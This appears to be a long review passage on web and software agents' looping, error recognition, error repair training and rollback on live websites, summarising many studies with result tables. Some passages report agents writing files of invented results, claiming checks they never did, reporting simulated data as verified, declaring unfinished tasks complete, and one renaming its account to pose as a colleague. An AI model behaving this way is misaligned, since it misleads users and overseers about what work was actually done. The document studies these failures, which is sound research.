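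Models that repeat useless actions can also fail to retry when a retry would help. In the researchers' first experiment, five of the six models retried after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases when the error message stayed in its usual place among the tool results. When the researchers removed the failed exchange and described it in a note alongside the user's request, the same five models responded correctly to temporary faults and incorrect arguments almost every time.

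However, removing the failed exchange also made Llama-3.1-8B keep calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Adding the instruction "Do not call any tool again." did not stop it in any of 60 cases. Putting the note in a new user message after the failed exchange stopped it in 59 of 60. The second study therefore kept the exchange and added the note after it. There, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 100% of cases, compared with 2% with the exchange removed and 95% with the original history unchanged.

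They also tested the new message with a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the message, the agent on Qwen3-8B made an average of 7.7 requests and wrote a file of invented results in 33% of runs. On Qwen3-32B, it averaged 3.8 requests and wrote such a file in 50% of runs. With the message, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. But the message had no measurable effect on a benchmark of 24 longer tasks.

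The technique needs an explicit error, and the harness has to recognise its type. On one set of tasks, the harness gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of the errors. The technique is harder to apply to web agents, because an unresponsive button usually produces no error message. A harness could supply one by comparing pages, but the comparison would not show whether the agent should wait, click elsewhere or give up.

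### Calling a stronger model when a loop starts

A loop can also signal that the agent needs help. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, a fast model that scores a list of permitted actions without writing out reasoning. When Jev is about to take the same action in the same observed state for the third time, the harness blocks it and lets an LLM choose the next two actions. Jev then resumes.

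One household task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Jev put an uncooled tomato in, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. The LLM opened it and took the tomato out, and Jev completed the task at step 34. Without the LLM, Jev had not finished by the 100-step limit.

The researchers tested this with seven LLMs in three text-based environments. They also tested a simpler rule that replaced Jev's repeated action with its next-best choice. The LLM figures are averages over all seven.

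| Who chooses the actions | Household tasks | Map navigation | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, with its next-best choice in place of repeats | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, with an LLM for two actions when a loop starts | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| An LLM at every step | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Calling the LLM only when the agent was in a loop succeeded almost as often as using it throughout in two of the environments, and cost 31% to 71% less on average. The test conditions were favourable because the environment lists every permitted action and describes its state in text. On a website, an advertisement or a changing clock can make two visits to the same page look different, so the harness would need a looser test for whether a state has recurred.

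### Do loops cause failure?

Runs with loops fail more often. On compressed CodeGym tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. But a hard task could cause both the loop and the failure, and a longer run gives the agent more opportunities to repeat itself.

One of Chen and colleagues' comparisons supports this second explanation. With the full history, the odds of failure were 1.6 times as high when a run contained a loop, and 2.0 times as high when the agent repeated a call and got a new result. Because these useful repeats were associated with failure at least as strongly as loops were, repetition of either kind may partly be a sign that the task is hard.

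Experiments that reduce loops are more informative. The next table shows the results on CodeGym, under compression, when Chen and colleagues trained models on different sets of pairs.

| Model and training pairs | Loop rate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, its own CodeGym pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, only pairs from other environments | 55.3% | 31.3% |
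| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, its own CodeGym pairs | 12.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, pairs from Qwen3-8B | 9.3% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 38.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, its own CodeGym pairs | 12.9% | 44.8% |

The models seem to learn something from the pairs besides avoiding repeats, and this may account for much of the gain of about seven points for each of the two larger models. The 14B model looped even less when it learned from the 8B model's pairs, but its success did not improve. The 8B model succeeded more often after training on pairs from other environments, although it looped almost as much as before. Each success rate has a margin of error of about five points because there were only 300 tasks, so none of these comparisons is conclusive on its own.

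For the 8B model, the loops mostly wasted time. On the 164 of 300 tasks where the trained model averaged four steps or fewer, it was right in 30.1% of runs and took 2.7 steps on average. The untrained model was right equally often on those tasks but took 13.0 steps. More aggressive training reduced the loop rate to 0.7%, but success fell to 19.3% because the agent finished after only 1.6 steps on average.

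When Lee and Choi used only the loop-recovery part of CANDID on the 30B model, loops became much less common, but the agent more often declared unfinished tasks complete. Even with both parts of CANDID, the agent succeeded at only 34 of the 192 tasks on which the harness intervened in a possible loop. Most of these tasks were probably too hard for the model whether or not it repeated itself.

Yu and colleagues' results provide the clearest evidence that loops can cause failure. Replacing Jev's repeated actions with its next-best choices raised its success at map navigation from 39% to 62% without giving it any new knowledge or reasoning ability, so the loops had been preventing it from completing tasks it could otherwise do. Help from an LLM raised success by a further 37 points, which suggests that most of the remaining failures came from Jev not knowing what to do instead.

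Jev probably benefits more from such a rule than a web agent would. It chooses from a short list of permitted actions, so its second choice has a reasonable chance of being useful. On a page with hundreds of links and buttons, the second most likely click may be as useless as the first.

A loop can also start too late to serve as a warning. In the cooking tasks, where some actions are irreversible, success was ten points lower with an LLM called only when Jev repeated itself than with the LLM used throughout. Jev may already have ruined an ingredient by the time it began to loop.

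## How often do agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

To correct a mistake, an agent needs evidence that it has made one, and usually it must also recognise what went wrong. In the flight search described earlier, the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar. The first evidence of the mistake was that the text had not reached the departure field. The agent then recognised the problem and returned to Delta's site.

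The process can fail at any of these stages. A shop's page may never show that an order is for pickup, the agent may overlook a label showing this, or it may read the label and still not change the order.

### Repairs in ordinary runs

That flight search comes from ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 runs in which Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors. For each error, they recorded when it began, when the agent first showed that it had noticed, and when the agent repaired it without outside help. A repair counted only if the record of the run confirmed it. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one.

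Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in OSWorld tasks, which use browsers and desktop programs, and 32.8% in web tasks from Online-Mind2Web. The number of errors per run differed between models.

| Test | Model | Runs | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| OSWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
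| OSWorld | Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them, leaving only a third as many unrepaired. Kimi K2.5 repaired a slightly smaller share than Sonnet 4.5 but made fewer errors. The tasks on which a model repaired all its errors also differed between models. All three did so on only 7.8% of the shared tasks where at least one did.

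The lower repair rate on web tasks doesn't show that websites make errors harder to repair, because the web agent, SeeAct, also ran on a different model and in a different harness. Its records contain no screenshots or full page copies, so the annotators relied on text feedback and details of the elements it selected, and may have missed some repairs. Among the OSWorld agents alone, the repair rate varies by 20 percentage points, almost as much as the 22-point gap between the two tests.

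Shahnovsky and Dror found a similar recovery rate for a different web agent. On WebArena, a step-by-step agent recovered from about 36% of its deviations from the path a human had taken, and an agent that planned all its actions in advance recovered from 31%. These rates are only roughly comparable with ReInBench's, because a deviation may be another valid route to the goal rather than an error.

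When agents did repair an error, they usually did so quickly. The median repair took two steps in OSWorld tasks, with a maximum of 78, and three steps in web tasks, with a maximum of 48. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after making it, but the time from recognition to repair varied more. In the "SEA" error, the agent took two steps to recognise the mistake and another three to repair it.

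These times don't fit the earlier repair model, in which every error has the same chance of repair at each step. A median of two steps would imply a chance of about 30% per step, so agents would repair 97% of errors within ten steps. But they never repaired 45% of the OSWorld errors. Unless most of those came near the end of a run, errors seem to fall into two groups, those the agent soon repairs and those it will probably never repair.

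In 172 of the 725 repairs, agents also fixed an error without showing that they had recognised it. For example, an agent may keep switching between two products although it has already found that only one fits the budget. It may then choose that one without ever mentioning the loop.

If a harness could predict which errors an agent would repair by itself, it could intervene only on the others. Duan and colleagues built a program, ReCoF, that makes this prediction from the agent's five most recent steps. It was correct for 74% to 77% of errors, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 67% for always predicting a repair. It still missed between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that agents never repaired, and the researchers did not test whether intervening based on its predictions would help.

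### Repairing only some errors

Among the 727 runs with errors and a recorded outcome, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. Partial repair may help so little because a task usually has several requirements. For example, an order is still wrong if the agent corrects the delivery date but leaves an extra kettle in the basket.

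The comparison is not entirely fair because a run with partial repair must contain at least two errors, while the other groups include runs with only one. Some of the difference may therefore come from harder tasks. Of the runs in which the agent repaired every recorded error, 40% still failed, possibly because the repairs used up too many steps or the annotators missed another error.

Selection may also explain the earlier finding that agents are better at repairing a type of error they have already repaired in the same run. An agent that has corrected one click in the wrong field has shown that it can handle that kind of mistake. It may repair later ones more often because they are easier for it, even if it learned nothing from the first repair.

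### Evidence that agents don't use

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, and their results are bleaker. The runs came from systems in which several LLM agents work together, mostly on questions that require research. In each run, the annotator looked for the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure.

These faults occurred early, at a median of 18% through the run. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent invented a fact or claimed to have done a check it never did, and in 11% it misread or dropped an observation.

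In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. Agents did not act on this evidence in 88% of those cases. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for instance, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the wrong state. The agents typically replanned their next action without revising the belief that had caused the problem, then returned to the same loop in a different form.

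Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two observations had shown that something was wrong, but the agent never went back to check who had received the message.

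The results of ReInBench and the 95-run study conflict less than they appear to, because the 95-run study was almost bound to find no successful repairs. It excluded successful runs and followed only faults that led to failure, which a fully repaired fault would be unlikely to do.

The study's own data suggest that agents did repair other errors in these runs. Human annotators had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The new annotation placed it later in 11 of those, usually because the agent had repaired the error that the humans marked. ReInBench likewise found that agents repaired an average of 37.8% of errors in unsuccessful runs.

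The finding that agents ignored contrary evidence depends less on the study's design, but it has other weaknesses. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, and there is no measure of how well it agreed with humans on whether evidence was present or ignored. Claude placed the fault within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. Contradictions are also easier to spot in a run known to have failed, and the study included no successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and still succeed.

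Some agents also lost the chance to repair mistakes later. In 16 of the 95 runs, a content filter crashed the coordinating agent, and the harness supplied a final answer that no agent had written.

According to the annotator, restoring the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of runs, but the researchers did not rerun any of them to test this.

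### Recognising an error is not enough

Recognition times in ReInBench cover only errors that agents later repaired. Researchers can measure recognition more generally by placing agents in a faulty state and observing how they respond.

GUI-RobustEval, in which Bu and colleagues replayed agents' mistakes on OSWorld, has 1,216 cases. Experts examined failed runs from 12 agents, found the action that caused each failure, and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The agent being tested takes over with the history in the format it normally uses, and a language model judges whether the agent recognises the error in its first response.

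GPT-5.1 recognised 33.9% of errors on its own, and 34.6% when a smaller model, Jedi-7B, turned its plans into clicks. When they took control of a task five steps after the mistake, GPT-5.1 alone completed 11.2% of the tasks and the pair completed 29.1%. Better clicking accounts for this gain more than recognition does, but some of it must come from ordinary steps, since Jedi helps with those as well as with repairs. Across the test, agents found it much harder to recover from errors in planning or in judging their own progress than from low-level slips.

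*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had six newer agents resume from states in their own failed runs, without telling them about the error. On average, they completed 15.6% of tasks when they recognised the error and 12.2% when they didn't. They often identified a problem but didn't fix it, or repaired only some of its consequences. One agent, Kimi-K3, completed 66.9% of tasks within three attempts from a clean start, but recognised only 7.8% to 18.5% of its own errors. These rates are lower than those in ReInBench because every test began from a run the agent had already failed.

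Models can be much better at recognising a failed action when asked about it. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma et al., 2025) showed models a phone screen before and after an action and asked whether the action had achieved a stated purpose. GPT-4o identified 93.1% of the failures, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified only 57.5%. An agent in the middle of a task is not asked this and has to decide for itself when to check.

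Agents may also find it harder to catch their own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites ReflecTool-Bench, a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising external ones.

### Learning to repair from spliced runs

Agents often learn from successful demonstrations, which contain few mistakes and therefore few examples of repair. This training can even weaken a model's ability to recognise errors. In the phone-screen test, Wu and colleagues' starting model, InternVL2.5-8B, identified 51.1% of failed actions. After ordinary training on software interfaces, it identified only 21.6%, because it judged more often that an action had worked. When the researchers added exercises in checking and undoing actions, the figure rose to 93.5%.

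To learn repair during a task, an agent needs examples that contain both a mistake and a good way out of it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, produce them by joining parts of different runs. Their method uses tree search in a training environment to find a failed run and a successful run that begin in the same way. The model identifies the first step in the failed run that it can recognise as wrong. The training example is then

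$$(s_1, \ldots, s_n,\; b_1, \ldots, b_k,\; \text{reflection},\; g_1, \ldots, g_m)$$

where $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ are the shared steps, $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ are the steps of the failed run up to and including the recognised error, and $g_1, \ldots, g_m$ are the remaining steps of the successful run. The reflection is a short statement that something has gone wrong. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these examples and repeated the whole process three times, so that the model could learn to find errors earlier.

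To test repair, the researchers took runs that the untrained model had failed, cut them at a random step, and let each trained model continue from there. The table gives scores out of 100, with partial credit on WebShop and SciWorld. SciWorld is a set of text-based science tasks, and TextCraft is a text-based crafting game.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | WebShop | SciWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
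| Its own perfect runs | 31.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Failed runs with a correction only at the end | 42.0 | 35.3 | 29.7 |
| Agent-R's spliced runs | 48.2 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Training on perfect runs barely improved the model's ability to repair mistakes in two of the three environments, and correcting errors early worked better than correcting them at the end. The runs used to test repair were cut off at random points, so some may not yet have contained the decisive mistake, and the scores also measure the ability to finish a task normally. Agent-R also raised the score on ordinary WebShop tasks from 19.7 to 63.9 and reduced repeated sequences of actions. DeLoop later reduced such repetition too, by training on escapes from loops.

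The splice has a weakness because the good steps began from the shared state, not the one the mistake left. In the kettle example, the failed run ticks "Pickup by Friday" and the successful run ticks "Delivery by Friday". Joining them would show the agent ticking the wrong box, admitting the mistake, ticking the right box, and seeing the correct list of kettles. On a real site, the pickup box would still be ticked. An agent could learn to announce a mistake without undoing it.

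### Inventing errors and replaying real ones

Wu and colleagues create mistakes without running the agent. In one method, a language model rewrites the goal of a successful phone run so that a correct action becomes a plausible mistake. If the agent opened Google Calendar as asked, the rewritten goal might require a different calendar app. They then train a model to recognise the mistake and take a suitable next step. If that step is Back, they assume the phone returns to exactly the same screen as before. In the other method, they insert a useless action, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page, and add a remark about it to the agent's next thought.

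They then trained the agent on its own mistakes in a set of Android tasks. For each failed run, a language model and the current agent wrote the correct action for the first wrong step and a suitable reaction to the mistake. On the harder tasks, success rose from 14.6% to 23.6% after training on the invented mistakes, then to 34.7% after training on the agent's own. Part of the second gain may come from avoiding errors rather than repairing them, since the training also showed the agent the correct action.

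Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, use real restored states, though for agents that call software tools instead of operating websites. They insert realistic tool failures, then restore the environment to its state just before the agent's first mistake. The agent continues from there with a hint about how to recover. If it completes the task, they remove the hint and keep the continuation for training. This avoids the inconsistency of a splice, but because the agent restarts before its mistake, it learns to respond well to a tool's failure, not to clean up after its own wrong action.

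Bu and colleagues' training method, RoTS, does put the agent in the state that its mistake produced. It starts with four runs of each task in a virtual machine and then adds branches in two ways. In successful runs, it looks for points at which the agent could easily have gone wrong. It scores each point $i$ by

$$f_i = (1-r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{p(i)}+1)}{V_i+1}}$$

where $r_i$ is the share of the agent's possible next actions that another model judges correct, $V_i$ is the number of times RoTS has already branched from that point, and $V_{p(i)}$ is the same count for the point before it. The constant $c$ controls how strongly the method favours less explored points. RoTS replays the run to the highest-scoring point and lets the agent continue, which often produces a new mistake.

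For failed runs, RoTS uses a model to compare neighbouring branches, find the likely error and write advice on how to recover. It then replays the actions that led to the faulty state, and an agent uses the advice to try to complete the task from there. The training data include only the steps that other models judge correct, but the mistakes remain in the history that the agent reads.

The researchers compared versions of this method with a similar budget for generating runs. Each version supplied 100,000 training steps for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

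| How they generated the training runs | Errors recognised | Tasks completed after an error | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs only | 19.9% | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| With branches from weak points | 22.5% | 14.4% | 19.6% |
| With guided recovery from errors | 28.3% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| With both | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

The full method nearly doubled the success rate after an error, but it raised success on ordinary OSWorld tasks by only 3.3 points. A larger model trained on 800,000 steps reached 47.4% on OSWorld and completed 33.8% of the tasks in all four attempts. Ordinary steps made up 90% of the training steps, so these results aren't evidence that repair training accounts for most of the model's ability.

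In another comparison, Bu and colleagues kept the ordinary training steps the same but replaced 10,000 reflections on human mistakes with reflections on agents' mistakes, which raised success after an error from 11.5% to 19.5%. Human demonstrators mostly make errors that are obvious at once, whereas an agent's error may become visible only several steps later.

Agents performed best when about 10% of their training steps involved reflection. At 30%, OSWorld success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflection steps. Even the final models sometimes wasted steps on too much reflection.

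## Why is it hard to go back on a real website?

Researchers who train agents to repair mistakes can often reset the virtual machine in which a mistake happened. On a live website, the agent controls only its own browser. Its actions can also change data on a shop's servers, at a bank or in another person's inbox, and returning to an earlier page may not undo those changes.

### What the agent has to restore

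Suppose the agent shopping for a kettle ticked the wrong delivery box, put an unsuitable kettle in the basket and paid for it. To go back, it would have to undo changes to the page's address, which may not record the filters, and to the page's contents, such as ticked boxes, typed text and open menus. It also changed the session, which is the information the site keeps about the visit, including the login and the basket. The shop now has an order on record, the bank has moved money, and a warehouse worker may already be packing the parcel.

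To choose again, the agent needs the list of results as it was after step 2, before it ticked the box. It could press Back, reopen the address from that point, or replay its search and price filter on a fresh page. In a test environment, it might also restore a snapshot, a complete copy of the browser and the site.

| What has changed | Back button | Reopening the address | Replaying the actions | Restoring a snapshot |
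|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Ticked boxes and typed text | Sometimes | Only what the address records | Yes, if the site responds as before | Yes |
| Basket | No | No | No | Yes |
| Order in the shop's records | No | No | No | Yes |
| Payment at the bank, parcel in the post | No | No | No | No |

On a live shopping site, the agent can at most save a copy of its own browser's state. That copy won't include the order, and often won't include the basket either. Replaying earlier actions can make things worse, because repeating "Add to basket" adds the item a second time.

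An agent that leaves a half-finished form can't tell from the browser alone whether its text will still be there when it returns. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) entered drafts into test pages in Chromium, Firefox and Safari and closed the tab. When they opened the address again, unsaved text in an ordinary text box was gone in all three browsers. The command for reopening a closed tab restored it in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, although the test set-ups also differed in other ways. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor (one with formatting buttons) never came back, while text that the page saved in the browser after every keystroke always did.

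### Actions that cannot be undone

Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing*, define reversibility for web actions. Let an action $a$ take the site from state $S$ to state $S'$. The action is reversible if a limited series of further actions $\pi$, such as closing a window or clearing a field, leads to a state $\tilde{S}$ that is equivalent to the original:

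$$S \xrightarrow{\;a\;} S' \xrightarrow{\;\pi\;} \tilde{S}, \qquad \tilde{S} \equiv S$$

Two states are equivalent if the agent is in the same place on the site and no lasting side effects remain. By this definition, scrolling, following links and editing an unsaved form are usually reversible. By default, the TESSARA system treats payments, permanent deletions and clicks on buttons such as "Save", "Submit" and "Send" as irreversible.

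Many actions fall between these two groups. Waghmare and Sufi grade actions on a five-level scale, from those that change nothing to those that are irreversible. An action is fully restorable only if somebody recorded the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The next level covers actions the agent can compensate for at a known cost, such as an order it can cancel for a small fee. Others can be undone only with a person's help, for example when the user has to call customer service. Sending a message is irreversible once someone has read it, even if the agent deletes it afterwards.

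Such a scale is hard to apply. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 software tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change anything, they marked 115 as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. The raters disagreed about whether an outsider might see the change and who would have to repair it. An agent must answer the same questions before it clicks.

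Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause harm if the outside world isn't restored too. Suppose the harness saves the agent's state just before a payment, the payment goes through, and the program crashes before recording it. The restored agent sees an unpaid basket and pays again. As *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains, the payment service can't recognise the repeat unless both requests carry the same identifier. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's history and environment together and keeps a separate record of earlier attempts, which reduces the loss of memory. Such a record could show the agent that it has already paid, but it can't reverse the payment.

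Restoring a snapshot can also erase other people's work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after an agent's edit, they lost every change that somebody else had made in the meantime. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's if they had changed different paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the program did not change the file. Restoring a snapshot of a shared website could cause the same loss. For example, restoring last night's copy of a shop's database would undo the agent's order and every other order placed since then.

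Little research addresses these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some kind of rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to reverse effects outside the agent. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that the undo screen should at least show users which completed steps the agent can reverse and which effects it can't. Otherwise, users may believe that rolling back the agent also cancelled an order it had placed.

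### Returning by address

The simplest methods save only page addresses and don't try to undo these outside effects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *See and Remember*, built an agent called V-GEMS that keeps visited addresses in a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. Before following a link, the agent adds the current address to the stack. If the new page is missing or obviously irrelevant, the agent removes the latest address and returns to that page. Its instructions also forbid clicking links to pages it has already visited, which guards against loops.

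The evaluation used 680 questions whose answers lay up to three links below a site's home page. The stack raised the average F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, from 0.50 to 0.59. Another module, which called a vision model when a page's text seemed inadequate, raised the score to 0.62 on its own, and adding the stack then raised it only to 0.64. Much of the stack's benefit therefore seems to have come from helping the agent recover from wrong turns it took because it could not see the page properly. The tasks only involved finding information, so the agent could nearly always return to an earlier state using just a page's address.

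*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide both when to go back and how far. After each action, the model compares the new page with the previous one and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it reads a list of its earlier steps, picks any one of them and writes a short summary of what it has learned. The harness then opens the address saved at that step and removes the later steps from the history. The summary stays in the model's input, along with a list of the actions the model has already tried from that page.

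The table shows their results on 342 WebVoyager tasks, averaged over three runs with a limit of 16 steps. The agent without rollback could still press Back.

| Model | Success without rollback | Success with rollback | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1% | 44.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.6% | 51.9% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a larger model's runs | 28.8% | 33.8% | 3.1 |

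The small untrained model went back more than eight times per task and gained almost nothing from it. After training on examples from the 72-billion-parameter model, it went back less often and benefited more. Going back helps only if the agent can tell a dead end from a page that looks unpromising, and has a better idea of what to do next. Even for the larger models the gains are modest, and the Qwen2.5-72B result is within the variation between runs. Rollback also made little difference with a limit of eight steps, since going back is useful only if the agent has enough steps left to try something else.

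Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reopening an address can't reverse lasting changes. In the kettle task, their method would recover the right list if the shop writes its filters into the address. Otherwise, the agent might get a list without the price limit and would have to notice that the limit is missing. If the agent has already put a kettle in the basket, the kettle will still be there.

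### Testing the way back first

WebOperator, built by Dihan and colleagues, goes further by restoring some of the page's contents and checking the result before relying on it. It separates temporary state, such as open menus and scroll position, from persistent state, such as cookies and the server's records. It calls an action safe if the action changes only temporary state and destructive if it changes anything persistent.

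As the agent works, WebOperator marks some pages as checkpoints. A checkpoint must look the same after a refresh and have a different address from the page before it. To return to an earlier state, WebOperator opens the nearest checkpoint in a second browser tab and replays the remaining actions there, such as scrolling or filling in a field.

Before each action it replays in a second tab, the agent compares the page with the copy it stored on its first visit. It checks only the element the action needs and the part of the page around it, because a changed advertisement would make a whole-page comparison fail. If these differ from the stored copy, the agent closes the second tab and tries another action, leaving the original tab as it was. If everything matches to the end, it switches to the second tab and continues.

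In the kettle example, WebOperator might open the saved search results, set the maximum price again and check that the delivery checkboxes are still in the same place. It could then tick the right one.

The second tab still shares a login and session with the first, so adding a kettle to the basket in one normally changes the basket in the other. WebOperator therefore has to avoid replaying destructive actions, which it tries to identify both before and after they happen. Before a click, it flags most buttons, except those with labels such as "Search" or "Back". After the action, it inspects the browser's network traffic, because requests that send data to be stored usually change something on the server, while requests that only fetch a page usually don't.

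When WebOperator detects a destructive action, it does not try to undo the action but discards all earlier states and treats the current page as a new starting point. This seems the right choice, because a list of results saved before a purchase no longer describes the agent's situation.

The advance check is crude. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged were destructive. It also never flags an action when the user isn't logged in, so it would miss a purchase made through guest checkout. The network check could catch that purchase only after it had happened.

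With GPT-4o and a limit of 20 steps, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks. About 40% of the successful runs went back at least once, but that share may overstate how many needed to. Dihan and colleagues also ran a comparison on 155 tasks, adding one component at a time, and its results support a more cautious estimate.

| Version of the agent | Success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
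| One proposed action per step | 47.7% | 74 |
| With invalid actions removed before execution | 53.5% | 83 |
| With several varied proposals per step, but no going back | 54.8% | 85 |
| With tree search and simple backtracking | 51.6% | 80 |
| With checkpoints and special handling of destructive actions | 51.6% | 80 |
| With rules that try safe actions first and delay risky or final ones | 58.7% | 91 |
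| With the trial run in a second tab | 60.0% | 93 |

The agent was already completing eleven more tasks before it could go back at all, mainly because it stopped attempting impossible actions such as clicking disabled buttons. With simple backtracking added, it completed five fewer. Better rules for choosing what to try next produced the largest single gain, while testing the return in a second tab added only two tasks. With 155 tasks, differences this small could be chance. Still, the results don't support the idea that backtracking is enough by itself, and they suggest that unreliable backtracking may do harm.

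Dihan and colleagues expect the method to struggle on pages that change constantly. If the stored copy of a page never matches the live one, every attempt to return fails, and the agent is limited to a single sequence of actions, as it would be without backtracking.

An agent can also fail because it doesn't know how far back to go. In one WebArena task, it had to post on a forum. It filled in the field for a web link, then the title and the text, and submitted the post. The site returned "500 Internal Server Error", which didn't identify the link field as the cause. The agent kept retrying until it failed. Even if it could have restored every earlier page perfectly, it would not have known which of its four steps to change.

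### How often going back works

TESSARA provides the most detailed figures by type of action. It writes automated tests for websites by planning a series of steps, generating code for each and running it in a browser. If a step keeps failing, it makes a new plan from the current page. If that also fails, it goes back to the last step that worked, or makes an entirely new plan if going back would mean undoing an action it classifies as irreversible.

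TESSARA went back in 218 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, and in 187 of these it produced a script that ran to the end. A script can run to the end on the wrong page, however, and across all WebVoyager tasks, 78.2% of TESSARA's scripts ran to the end but only 59.3% also reached a state that satisfied the task. On WorkArena's business software, where many tasks involve forms and filtered lists, TESSARA went back in more than half of the 341 tasks and succeeded in 60.4% of those.

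The next table covers all 1,118 attempts to go back across WebVoyager, WorkArena and a set of visual web tasks. An attempt counted as a success if TESSARA could continue without making an entirely new plan.

| What TESSARA went back from | Attempts | Success | Typical reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 94 | 90% | The layout changed |
| Clicks on links, tabs and menus | 422 | 88% | It kept choosing the wrong link |
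| Edits to an unsaved form | 221 | 82% | The site saved or checked the entries automatically |
| Menus that open when the pointer passes over them | 165 | 76% | Unstable timing or overlapping elements |
| Steps that combine several actions | 114 | 52% | The subgoal itself was wrong |
| Submitting or confirming a form | 102 | 41% | The server had already stored the change |

Consistent with the layers of state, going back usually works when an action has changed only the view and often fails once it has reached the server. Some sites save a form before the user presses anything, so the boundary between the two isn't always visible, as the 82% for unsaved forms shows.

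The 41% for submitted forms probably includes some, such as search boxes, that changed nothing lasting, and it may include others where the script could continue despite the stored change. It therefore doesn't mean that Dhulipala and colleagues found a way to undo two in five submissions. Steps that combined several actions failed for a different reason, because returning to the right page doesn't help an agent that has misunderstood the task.

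The study did not test a version of TESSARA that lacked only the ability to go back, so it doesn't show how many tasks going back saved. One version had to regenerate the whole script after a failure and did worse than the full system, but it also lacked the step-by-step checks. SeeAct, an earlier agent, failed 179 of the 187 WebVoyager tasks in which going back led TESSARA to a working script. But TESSARA also plans and checks its work differently from SeeAct, and could have completed some of these tasks without going back.

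In *BEAP-Agent*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) observed that agents often notice an error only several steps after making it, so undoing just the latest action is seldom enough. Their agent, tested on OSWorld's desktop tasks, can try to return to a state several steps back. It has no saved copy of that state to restore, so it uses its history to work out which clicks and keystrokes will take it there. GPT-4o then checks whether it has arrived. If it has, the agent records the failed path and makes a new plan that avoids it.

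The agent tried to go back in 35.8% of the 369 tasks. It reached a usable state in 65.5% of attempts overall and in more than 80% of attempts in the Chrome browser. Each attempt took 2.72 steps on average, a small share of the 50-step limit.

The overall success rate was 28.2% with backtracking and 26.3% without it. That is a difference of about seven tasks, although the agent tried to go back in about 132. In most of those tasks, then, it either failed to return, returned but still could not finish, or would have succeeded anyway. Removing the component that tracks progress, updates the plan and decides when to go back lowered success further, to 23.6%.

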